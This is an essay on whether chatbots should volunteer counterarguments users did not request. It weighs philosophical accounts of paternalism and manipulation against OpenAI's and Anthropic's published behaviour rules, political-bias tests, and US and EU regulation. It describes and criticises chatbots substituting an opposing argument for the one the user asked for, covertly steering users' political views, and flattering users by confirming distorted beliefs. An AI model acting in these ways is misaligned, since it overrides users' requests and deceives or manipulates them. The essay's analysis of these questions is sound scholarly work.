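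Mill firmly opposed paternalism, but he objected to forcing people to do things for their own good, not to reasoning with them. In Chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, he says that considerations to aid a person's judgment may be offered, or "even obtruded on him", as long as that person is the final judge. A volunteered sentence about recounts easily passes this test. A substituted argument is more doubtful, because the user can still judge it but can no longer choose which argument to hear.

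Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Claude's maker, Anthropic, make a similar distinction. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI could weaken users' control over their own lives. They define people as losing control to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They warn that an AI may do harm by replacing the user's value judgments with its own, even when the aim is to help. So a chatbot can tell the mail-voting user what a recount can do, but it shouldn't tell them that convenience matters more than secrecy.

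Agreement can also weaken people's control. In some of the worrying conversations, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it declared that someone who wasn't there was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Severe distortion of reality was the most common severe problem, but it was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An objection would probably have helped the user keep control in those conversations.

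### Is staying silent neutral?

Supporters of balance also argue that a chatbot shapes beliefs whatever it does. It has to put something first and leave something out, and Leung and Urminsky found that the slant of an answer affects what readers believe. If influence is unavoidable, it seems better to choose a good one.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, answers a similar argument about cafeterias. Some food has to be at eye level, and diners will take more of it, but nobody has to put it there for that reason. Deliberate steering is therefore avoidable even if some influence is not. So the argument from silence shows that a designer is partly responsible for the foreseeable effects of a one-sided answer, but not that every other way of influencing the user is just as acceptable.

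The user shares responsibility for a one-sided answer, but how much depends on the request. Few of the people who wrote slanted queries in Leung and Urminsky's study meant to confirm a belief, so a query like "problems with mail voting" is weak evidence that someone has chosen to hear only one side. "Give me only the arguments against" is strong evidence of that choice, and adding the other side anyway can't be defended as filling a gap the user overlooked.

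### What makes an influence unfair?

Under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". A small fine for skipping the supporters' case would fail that test, and so would an opt-out menu that took ten minutes to find.

It is less clear that an added argument is a nudge. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) distinguishes nudging from informing, persuading and coercing. Putting healthy food at eye level makes people more likely to choose it without telling them anything about it, but the sentence about recounts gives the user a reason. The nudge is in where and when the sentence appears and whether the user has to do something to avoid it. A nudge also isn't necessarily fair, since a greedy seller can nudge customers too.

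"Online Manipulation" (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator steers a person's decision without the person realizing it, typically by exploiting some weakness in how they decide. The person then can't say why they decided as they did, so the decision is less their own. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion openly takes away their acceptable options. On this account, secretly instructing an AI system to argue against its users is wrongful manipulation, even if every argument is sound.

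Robert Noggle proposed a different test in "Manipulative Actions" (1996). He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have a proper setting. Belief should fit the evidence, for instance, and fear should fit the danger. Manipulating someone means trying to move their levers away from the settings the manipulator considers right for them. On this account, manipulation can be open. A parent who says "After all I've done for you" may be obviously trying to make a child feel guiltier than the situation warrants. An honest mistake isn't manipulation, because the person who makes it was aiming at the right setting.

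An AI may have no view about what a person should believe, want or feel, so it makes more sense to apply Noggle's test to its designer. Suppose a company knows that frightening stories about disabled people losing their vote change more minds than facts about recounts, and instructs its chatbot to use whichever works best. That is manipulation on Noggle's account, even if the chatbot tells people what it is doing.

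### Can a nudge be a reason?

Many critics object to nudges because they think nudges bypass people's reasoning. Levy (2019) rejects that premise in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, arguing that a default or a prominent position often works as an implicit recommendation and that following a good recommendation is rational.

One of Levy's examples is an experiment in which lung specialists considered whether a patient should have a scan. When the decision was entirely theirs, 54% ordered one. When they heard that another doctor had already ordered it, only 29% cancelled it. The patient's symptoms were the same in both cases, so the researchers attributed the difference to an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

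On this view, a chatbot that raises an objection is also recommending that the user take it seriously. That is helpful if the chatbot raises objections only when it has found good ones. If it always raises one, regardless of merit, the recommendation is worthless, and users who trust it have a bad reason to take the objection seriously. Levy accepts that nudges can threaten autonomy in this way, much as lies do. Deliberate balance can therefore mislead people by implying that a weak objection deserves attention, even though it takes the form of an appeal to their reasoning.

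Grundmann thinks Levy overestimates how much people reason when they are nudged. Many people keep a default because changing it takes effort, without regarding it as advice. Similarly, someone may read the second half of a two-sided answer only because it is there. But that half is still an argument, and it won't have much effect unless they think about it.

Grundmann himself argues that a nudge can give someone knowledge even if it bypasses their reasoning. In his example, a party leader is guilty of murder beyond reasonable doubt, but loyal members refuse to believe it. A court's public relations manager chooses unflattering photographs and tells the story in a way that makes the leader seem suspicious. One member comes to dislike the leader and therefore believes the verdict.

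Grundmann allows that this member may know the leader is guilty, if the manager knows the facts, wants people to believe the truth, and steers them towards it systematically and effectively. This follows only if knowledge is just true belief formed by a method that couldn't easily have produced a false one, and if the manager counts as part of that method. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Grundmann also leaves open whether anyone *should* nudge people like this, since it may violate their autonomy and does nothing to make them less biased next time.

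His argument applies only narrowly to deliberate balance. It might defend an AI that steers a user towards a well-established fact about vaccines, but not one that chooses its side based on the user's view. The basic-income chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so it can't have been steering both groups towards the truth unless the truth lay somewhere between them.

Most volunteered objections don't need this defence. Grundmann distinguishes the photographs from merely drawing someone's attention to relevant evidence, which leaves their deliberation intact. Levy similarly defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to evidence. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a psychological process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Geoff Keeling objected that such nudges don't respect autonomy. Levy replied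 in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they *may* threaten it in some circumstances.

However, good reasoning by the user doesn't settle whether a prompt is manipulative. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but warns that a designer can use their reasoning to lead them to the conclusion the designer wants. For example, a user may think carefully about five arguments on the screen and draw the right conclusion from them without knowing that a campaign picked all five.

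### Four ways of raising the other side

Applying the accounts to the same cases shows most clearly where they agree and disagree. Suppose the user opposes mail voting. The chatbot could offer to give the best objection to that view whenever the user wants it, or it could give a two-sided answer. It could also replace the requested argument with one in favour of mail voting and explain why, as BEA did in the laboratory. Or it could spend weeks slipping such arguments into conversations about other things.

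| | Standing offer | Two-sided answer | Explained substitution | Covert argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it paternalistic? (Ahlstrom-Vij) | No, the user decides | Slightly, but the user still gets their own side | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to improve the user's beliefs |
| Is it easy to avoid? (Thaler and Sunstein) | Yes | Yes, by skipping half | Only if the user can get the requested argument by asking again | No, the user doesn't know there is anything to avoid |
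| Is it hidden? (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it aim to make belief or feeling worse? (Noggle) | No, if the objection is fair | No, unless the designer knows the balance is false | No, if the argument is sound | Perhaps not about mail voting, but it misleads the user about the chatbot |
| Does it bypass reasoning? (Levy, Grundmann) | No | Hardly, though inertia keeps people reading | No | Not entirely, since the user still reads arguments |

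On all the accounts, the standing offer is acceptable if the objection is fair, and there is little wrong with the two-sided answer if the evidence is divided. If the evidence isn't divided, the two-sided answer is manipulative by Noggle's test only if the designer knows this, though the user is equally misinformed either way.

Concerns about manipulation and paternalism lead to the most sharply different verdicts on explained substitution. The AI is completely open about the substitution, and a sound argument in favour of mail voting appeals to the user's reason, so neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would call it manipulation. But it is the clearest case of paternalism among the four, because it overrides a request the user has just made. Explaining the substitution doesn't change that, so someone who cares about people directing their own inquiries will think it worse than a two-sided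 answer, even though someone who worries only about manipulation will find it harmless.

Covert argument fails more of these tests than the others do, but for different reasons. For Susser and colleagues, secrecy alone makes it manipulative. For Noggle, it is manipulative because the designer wants the user to believe, falsely, that the chatbot is only helping with a budget or a job application. Levy's and Grundmann's views help least here, because a covert argument can be a good reason. Asking only whether an influence bypasses reasoning misses the deception. If a lobbyist poses as a neutral neighbour, the neighbours have a right to be angry even if the lobbyist's arguments are excellent.

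De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist an influence they don't know about. If they are right, an inability to resist doesn't explain what is wrong with secrecy. The basic-income experiment fits their view, since eight weeks of covert argument barely changed anyone's views. But the small effect doesn't excuse the method, just as finding nothing interesting in someone's diary doesn't excuse reading it.

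### What an AI adds

People have always raised objections nobody asked for, and philosophers developed most of these accounts with people in mind. But an AI can do three things that make the same behaviour more worrying.

An AI system can infer what someone believes without asking, from a remark about how an aunt voted or from months of earlier conversations. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google expect future systems to remember people's preferences over long periods and anticipate needs they haven't expressed. They see this as an opportunity, since such a system could suggest useful things to explore. But a system that can tell when someone needs to hear the other side has also built a record of their politics, which the user may never have agreed to, whether or not they find the opposing argument useful.

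A chatbot can also tailor an argument to the user. If the user is worried about lost ballots, a good objection addresses that worry, perhaps by explaining ballot tracking, so some tailoring is part of paying attention. But if the chatbot knows the user feels guilty about not visiting their aunt, it could say that people who oppose mail voting are abandoning elderly relatives. That reply is also personal, but it doesn't address the user's reason. A rough test is whether the AI would choose the same argument if its goal were for the user to understand the other side, whether or not they changed their mind. With that goal, it would still bring up ballot tracking but would leave out the remark about relatives.

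Finally, one company can influence a very large number of people. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If a chatbot with 800 million users raised the same point with 1% of them and persuaded 1% of those, 80,000 people would change their minds. The percentages are invented, but at that scale an effect too small to matter in one conversation can matter in an election. A chatbot's mistakes also all push people in the same direction, whereas the mistakes our friends make when they argue with us partly cancel out because different friends raise different objections.

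Goldman's courtroom is a poor model for a chatbot. A judge controls what a dozen jurors hear about one case, under published rules, with lawyers on both sides who can object and a higher court that can overturn the result. A company can change its chatbot's instructions for many users overnight without telling anyone. Even so, large scale doesn't by itself make a practice wrong. In the collection edited by Bernal and Axtell, Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel conclude that Facebook's efforts against fake news and "epistemic bubbles", which are much like self-imposed filter bubbles, are paternalistic but permissible.

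### What disclosure fixes

The usual remedy for hidden influence is to tell users that a chatbot may challenge them, but this works only if they know it at the time. A notice on a settings page does little for a user who read it months earlier. A short label on the argument itself does much more, for example "You didn't ask for this, but it's the main objection to your point about lost ballots." Users can see from the label that the chatbot has guessed their position, so someone who holds the opposite view and was only preparing for a debate can correct it.

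In the experiment that Hedrih reported, labeling political messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Telling users that a chatbot has been instructed to raise opposing arguments may also weaken the effect of those arguments less than designers might fear.

Disclosure doesn't make unrequested balance less paternalistic, because people are still not asked whether they want it. Nor does it resolve the problem of manipulation on Noggle's account. Labeling a paragraph "The next paragraph is meant to make you feel guilty" would be honest, but the paragraph would be just as manipulative. Weak objections also remain weak when they are disclosed, and the disabled voter still has to read a case against their ballot.

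### What consent fixes

On Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, an interference isn't paternalistic if people have agreed to it, and Croce mentions that Joel Feinberg took a similar view even of coercive rules. Consent could therefore make substitution acceptable. A user might tell the chatbot, "When I ask for more reasons on my side, give me one from the other side first." They would then be choosing how to run their own inquiry, perhaps because they know they won't feel like asking for the other side at the time.

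People can even consent to some secrecy. Bernal and Axtell point out that scientists agree to blinded experiments, in which they don't know who is receiving which treatment, because they accept that knowing could bias them. Similarly, someone could agree to a month of unannounced counterarguments to test how well they respond. They would know about the test in advance, though not which remarks were part of it, whereas an ordinary user would only find out afterwards.

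The agreement has to be specific to count for much. Someone who agrees to "a more thoughtful assistant" hasn't agreed to hear the case against their own marriage. Users' satisfaction with the result doesn't show consent either, since that standard would justify flattery better than balance. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs and choices.

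Ahlstrom-Vij would stress that people who overrate their own reasoning are the least likely to consent, so a design that requires consent will mostly reach people who are already willing to listen. If a company waits for consent, many users will never hear an objection. Whether that is a failure depends on whether improving their beliefs was the company's job.

### What an off switch fixes

A switch that turns off unrequested objections is the best answer to users who have already heard them or have something else to do. If people can find the switch, it also makes the nudge easy to avoid, as Thaler and Sunstein require. Saying "just give me my side" in the conversation should have the same effect.

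A switch that turns off opposing arguments helps less with disputes about a person's rights, because a disabled voter, for example, learns that they need it only after reading the argument. A switch for single topics would let them keep objections on everything else, but the company would then hold a list of the subjects on which each user doesn't want to be challenged. That list could reveal more than the users' opinions do, and a persuasive system could exploit it. Applying the choice to a single conversation and then deleting it avoids this problem, but users have to choose again each time.

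Grundmann's point about inertia applies here, because users can leave a default setting on without agreeing with it. To find out how many users actually want objections, a company could make some new users choose between the two settings before they start. If 60% of them choose objections, while 95% of other users leave objections on when that is the default, inertia accounts for much of the difference.

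An off switch doesn't help users of the covert chatbot, because nobody looks for a way to turn off something they don't know about. It also doesn't reduce one company's influence over everyone who leaves the setting unchanged, since the company still decides which objection is best.

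## What do chatbot makers and governments require?

Many users never change a chatbot's defaults, so the company's default instructions matter a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a large part of theirs. Neither company tells its chatbot to routinely argue against users, though OpenAI has moved somewhat in that direction since 2024. US and EU rules mostly address other problems.

OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for the document is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

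### From "I'm not here to persuade you" to "Change my mind"

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*), which would have ruled out most deliberate attempts to present opposing arguments. In an example from *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model may reply, "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!"

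That answer is a reasonable way to end a conversation with someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't want to argue, but as a first response it leaves a false belief in place. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, the head of an AI training company, who called the rule a slippery slope for "dangerous misinformation". The rule is also hard to combine with another default on the same list, which was to assume an objective point of view, because an objective answer about the shape of the Earth ought to change a flat-Earther's mind.

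In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a longer Model Spec based partly on "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rules on opinions appear under the heading "Seek the truth together" (OpenAI, 2025). The model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by emphasizing some viewpoints and omitting others, or by refusing to discuss a controversial topic. By default, it should also take an objective point of view. On factual questions it should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, and on most moral questions it should describe different perspectives without taking a stance.

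The examples are more informative than the principles.

| The user's request | What OpenAI wants | What OpenAI counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Should the wealthy pay more tax? | Arguments for and against | (no example given) |
| Argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys | The case for the limit | Declining, and mentioning the limit's drawbacks |
| Taxes are bad, change my mind | The case for taxes | Replying that the user is entitled to an opinion |
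| Is it OK to celebrate Independence Day? | A cheerful yes | Bringing up the country's unfinished work on equality and justice |

The third row nearly reverses the 2024 default. A reply much like the one OpenAI recommended for the flat-Earther now counts as a mistake, at least when the user has asked for persuasion.

The closest example to an unrequested counterargument is the Independence Day response, which OpenAI rejects for its heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection. But that user wanted reassurance about a holiday, whereas someone who distrusts mail voting because their aunt's ballot got lost is making an argument. Two other passages could support replying to it. One describes the model as a firm sounding board that isn't afraid to challenge a user's thinking. The other treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of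 lying. It is debatable whether ballot tracking meets that standard, but a designer could cite these passages to defend mentioning it.

OpenAI also wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. This avoids the worst of false balance, but it leaves open what the model should do when the two measures conflict, as with a popular belief that has little evidence behind it.

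The objective point of view is only a default. A user can override it with a request like "just give me my side", and a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can override it too. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about this instruction. A group that opposes mail voting could build a chatbot that presents only its case. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where customization by third parties must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

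### Overlooked considerations

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also doesn't want the model to shape its answers to please users. The model may argue for one side if a user requests it, but its default is to be objective.

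*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most directly relevant to deliberate balance, which concerns what a user would want after thinking again. In it, OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, isn't much use in cases the user didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse".

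OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and can raise these when appropriate. But it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In OpenAI's example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they may regret it, but that person still decides whether to send it.

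Suppose the mail-voting user asks for help with a letter to a newspaper about their aunt's ballot. The model predicts that they would want to know about ballot tracking, since a reader may bring it up. It can write the letter and mention tracking underneath, or ask whether the letter should address it. It can't quietly soften the letter on the prediction that the user will come to support mail voting. Of the five degrees, the rule allows offering or volunteering a counterargument and counts strongly against substituting one.

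Mill thought that people benefit from hearing the other side whether or not they want to. OpenAI has the model raise a point for the narrower reason that this particular user would probably care about it. The rule therefore gives the model no reason to remind an election official about recounts.

Regret about an email is also much easier to predict than a change of political opinion. People often regret an angry email by the next morning, and most know this about themselves. A chatbot has no comparable way to know whether someone would, on reflection, care more about the convenience of mail voting or the privacy of a polling booth. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The email example has the same weakness when it is used as a guide to political questions.

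Under its new guidance on context, OpenAI wants the model to use past conversations and memories without overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work this information in silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for remembering that someone is vegetarian, but if the model uses a remark about the aunt from three months ago to choose an objection, the user may not realize why that objection has appeared. A short explanation would help, even if it made the response sound less natural.

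Public support for the Spec also seems weakest on the subjects where this matters most. In an earlier exercise, OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of an AI model applying the Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity as a principle, but disagreements clustered around topics such as political content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

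### Presenting and pushing

Anthropic relies less on rules. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any rules Anthropic might have written, and to find the best action where those rules would fail. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the gap has, if anything, widened.

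Judgment is useful because the value of an objection depends on details that are hard to cover with a rule, such as whether the user has a debate in an hour. But it also means users can't easily predict when Claude will raise one.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that, on Anthropic's own platforms, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked, Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognize. It should generally avoid unsolicited judgment or persuasion. So Claude should present both sides when asked "Is mail voting a good idea?" but give a good list of arguments against it when asked "What are the arguments against mail voting?"

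The post also lists character traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024 by rewarding responses that better match them. One trait, which covers topics that might involve bias, includes the words "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Under this trait, Claude's role is to inform people by presenting objective data, without suggesting that they need to change their mindset.

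A chatbot can present a fact or use the same fact to push the user. "Officials can recount mail ballots because they are on paper" presents it. "Ask yourself why you distrust a system that officials can recount" pushes, because it treats the user's opinion as a fault to correct. A chatbot also pushes if it repeats the first sentence after the user has heard and rejected it, even if it does so politely.

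The line is clear enough for wording, but not for deciding who hears the fact. Claude is presenting information if it mentions recounts to everyone who asks about mail voting, but it is challenging an existing belief if it mentions them only to people it identifies as opponents, however neutral the sentence sounds. Levy's account of nudges suggests that offering an argument unasked also recommends taking it seriously. Read literally, the trait permits a two-sided answer but discourages volunteering a counterargument, and it would rule out a system like BEA.

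Facts are an exception, because Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on any topic. If the user claims that nobody can recount mail ballots, Claude has to contradict them. Telling the user about ballot tracking is harder to classify, because it makes their reason look weaker but doesn't correct a false claim. Claude could give the information without adding that they should think again.

The companies therefore differ less than their wording suggests. OpenAI describes a model that isn't afraid to challenge users' thinking, and Anthropic describes one that doesn't see this as its job, but both sets of rules allow a sentence about tracking and neither favours a lecture. Anthropic calls its character training experimental and regularly revises the traits, so current Claude models may not have been trained on this exact wording. Customers who build products on Claude don't have to follow the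 standards for political discussion, as long as they comply with Anthropic's usage policy.

### The paired-prompts test

To measure whether Claude treats political sides alike, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing positions. A pair might ask for an essay in favour of mail voting and an essay against it. The November 2025 test had 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

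- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a "however" or a full counterargument.
- Refusals is whether the model declines to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
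| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not in the top four |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not in the top four |

Anthropic first reported Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views as 28%, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later. Refusals were rare, at 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4, the highest rate.

A model can rank high on one of the first two measures and lower on the other. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views nearly as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was much less even-handed. Gemini was the most even-handed model but was not among the four that mentioned the other side most often. A model that writes equally strong, one-sided essays for and against mail voting could score 100% for even-handedness and 0% for opposing perspectives. Adding a counterargument only to the essay against mail voting would raise its score for opposing perspectives to 50%, but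 the model would then be treating the two users differently.

A low score for opposing perspectives may be appropriate, because the test includes requests to argue for a position and to write persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Someone who wants a persuasive essay against mail voting may want it to rebut supporters' argument about recounts, but probably doesn't want a paragraph conceding that supporters are right. However, someone who asks Claude to evaluate the evidence needs to hear the findings on both sides.

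A single percentage can't show whether a model acknowledges opposing arguments when users want it to. Suppose a model answers 50 requests for persuasive essays and 50 requests to evaluate evidence, and acknowledges the other side in 35 answers. It scores 35% whether those answers are all evaluations or all essays. In the first case, it is doing roughly what users asked. In the second, it is adding opposing arguments to essays that were meant to be one-sided and leaving them out of every evaluation. Separate figures for each type of task would be far more useful to a designer who wants deliberate balance.

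A high score also doesn't show that users got a fair account of the other side, because the slanted answers in Leung and Urminsky's experiment would all have counted as acknowledging the other side.

Small differences between the models' scores may not mean much, for several reasons. The Claude models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers in place of Sonnet 4.5, the two graders' scores correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness but only 0.76 for opposing perspectives. The test focused mainly on US politics, and it covered one reply at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that gradually shifts towards its user's views over a ten-minute conversation. An AI graded the answers, whereas maximum equal approval depends on what people on each side think. Both Claude models are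 now more than a year old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging how Claude behaves today.

Published rules are weak evidence of how chatbots behave. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six companies against developers' rules for model behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, even though OpenAI's models tended to do better than others at presenting varied political opinions. A chatbot can apparently be good at presenting several views but less good at letting people choose among them. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec in March, which makes it easier for outsiders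 to check.

### Federal purchases in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

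In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement with documents such as the system prompt or the model's specification, without handing over the model's internal parameters.

The order doesn't mention unrequested counterarguments, so its effect on them depends on how a chatbot uses them. An agency's chatbot that gave everyone both sides of the mail-voting debate would be unlikely to violate it. One that challenged supporters and opponents alike, and told them it was doing so, would probably also comply, since it favours neither side. A chatbot instructed to challenge only opponents of mail voting would have a partisan judgment built in. Secret instructions to challenge everyone are harder to classify, because the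 order is mainly about which ideology a model favours and much less about how it tries to influence people.

Its indirect effect could be wider. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to train it once to satisfy both. That would favour caution about politics in general, including about raising objections.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to consumer chatbots. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks the ban has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

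The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

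A chatbot that openly volunteers the point about recounts doesn't meet the first condition, and it leaves the user better informed. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban also exclude lawful persuasion. Explained substitution falls outside the ban for the same reason, however paternalistic it is. The ban targets deception and harm, and a chatbot can ignore what users asked for without deceiving or harming them.

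Covert argument is a closer case. The chatbot in the basic-income experiment hid its purpose from users, so a regulator could call its technique deceptive. But it would be difficult to show that a sentence or two in favour of a policy appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide, especially since eight weeks of such messages had so little effect. Harm would be even harder to show, because the Act's preamble mentions damage to physical or psychological health and to financial interests, and a changed opinion about a basic income is none of these. The ban would more plausibly apply to a chatbot that secretly frightened a sick person out of medical treatment.

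The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, which brings extra duties but not a ban. A campaign's persuasive chatbot could fall into this category, but there is a good argument that a system built only to show people both sides does not. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to reveal that the AI has instructions to disagree.
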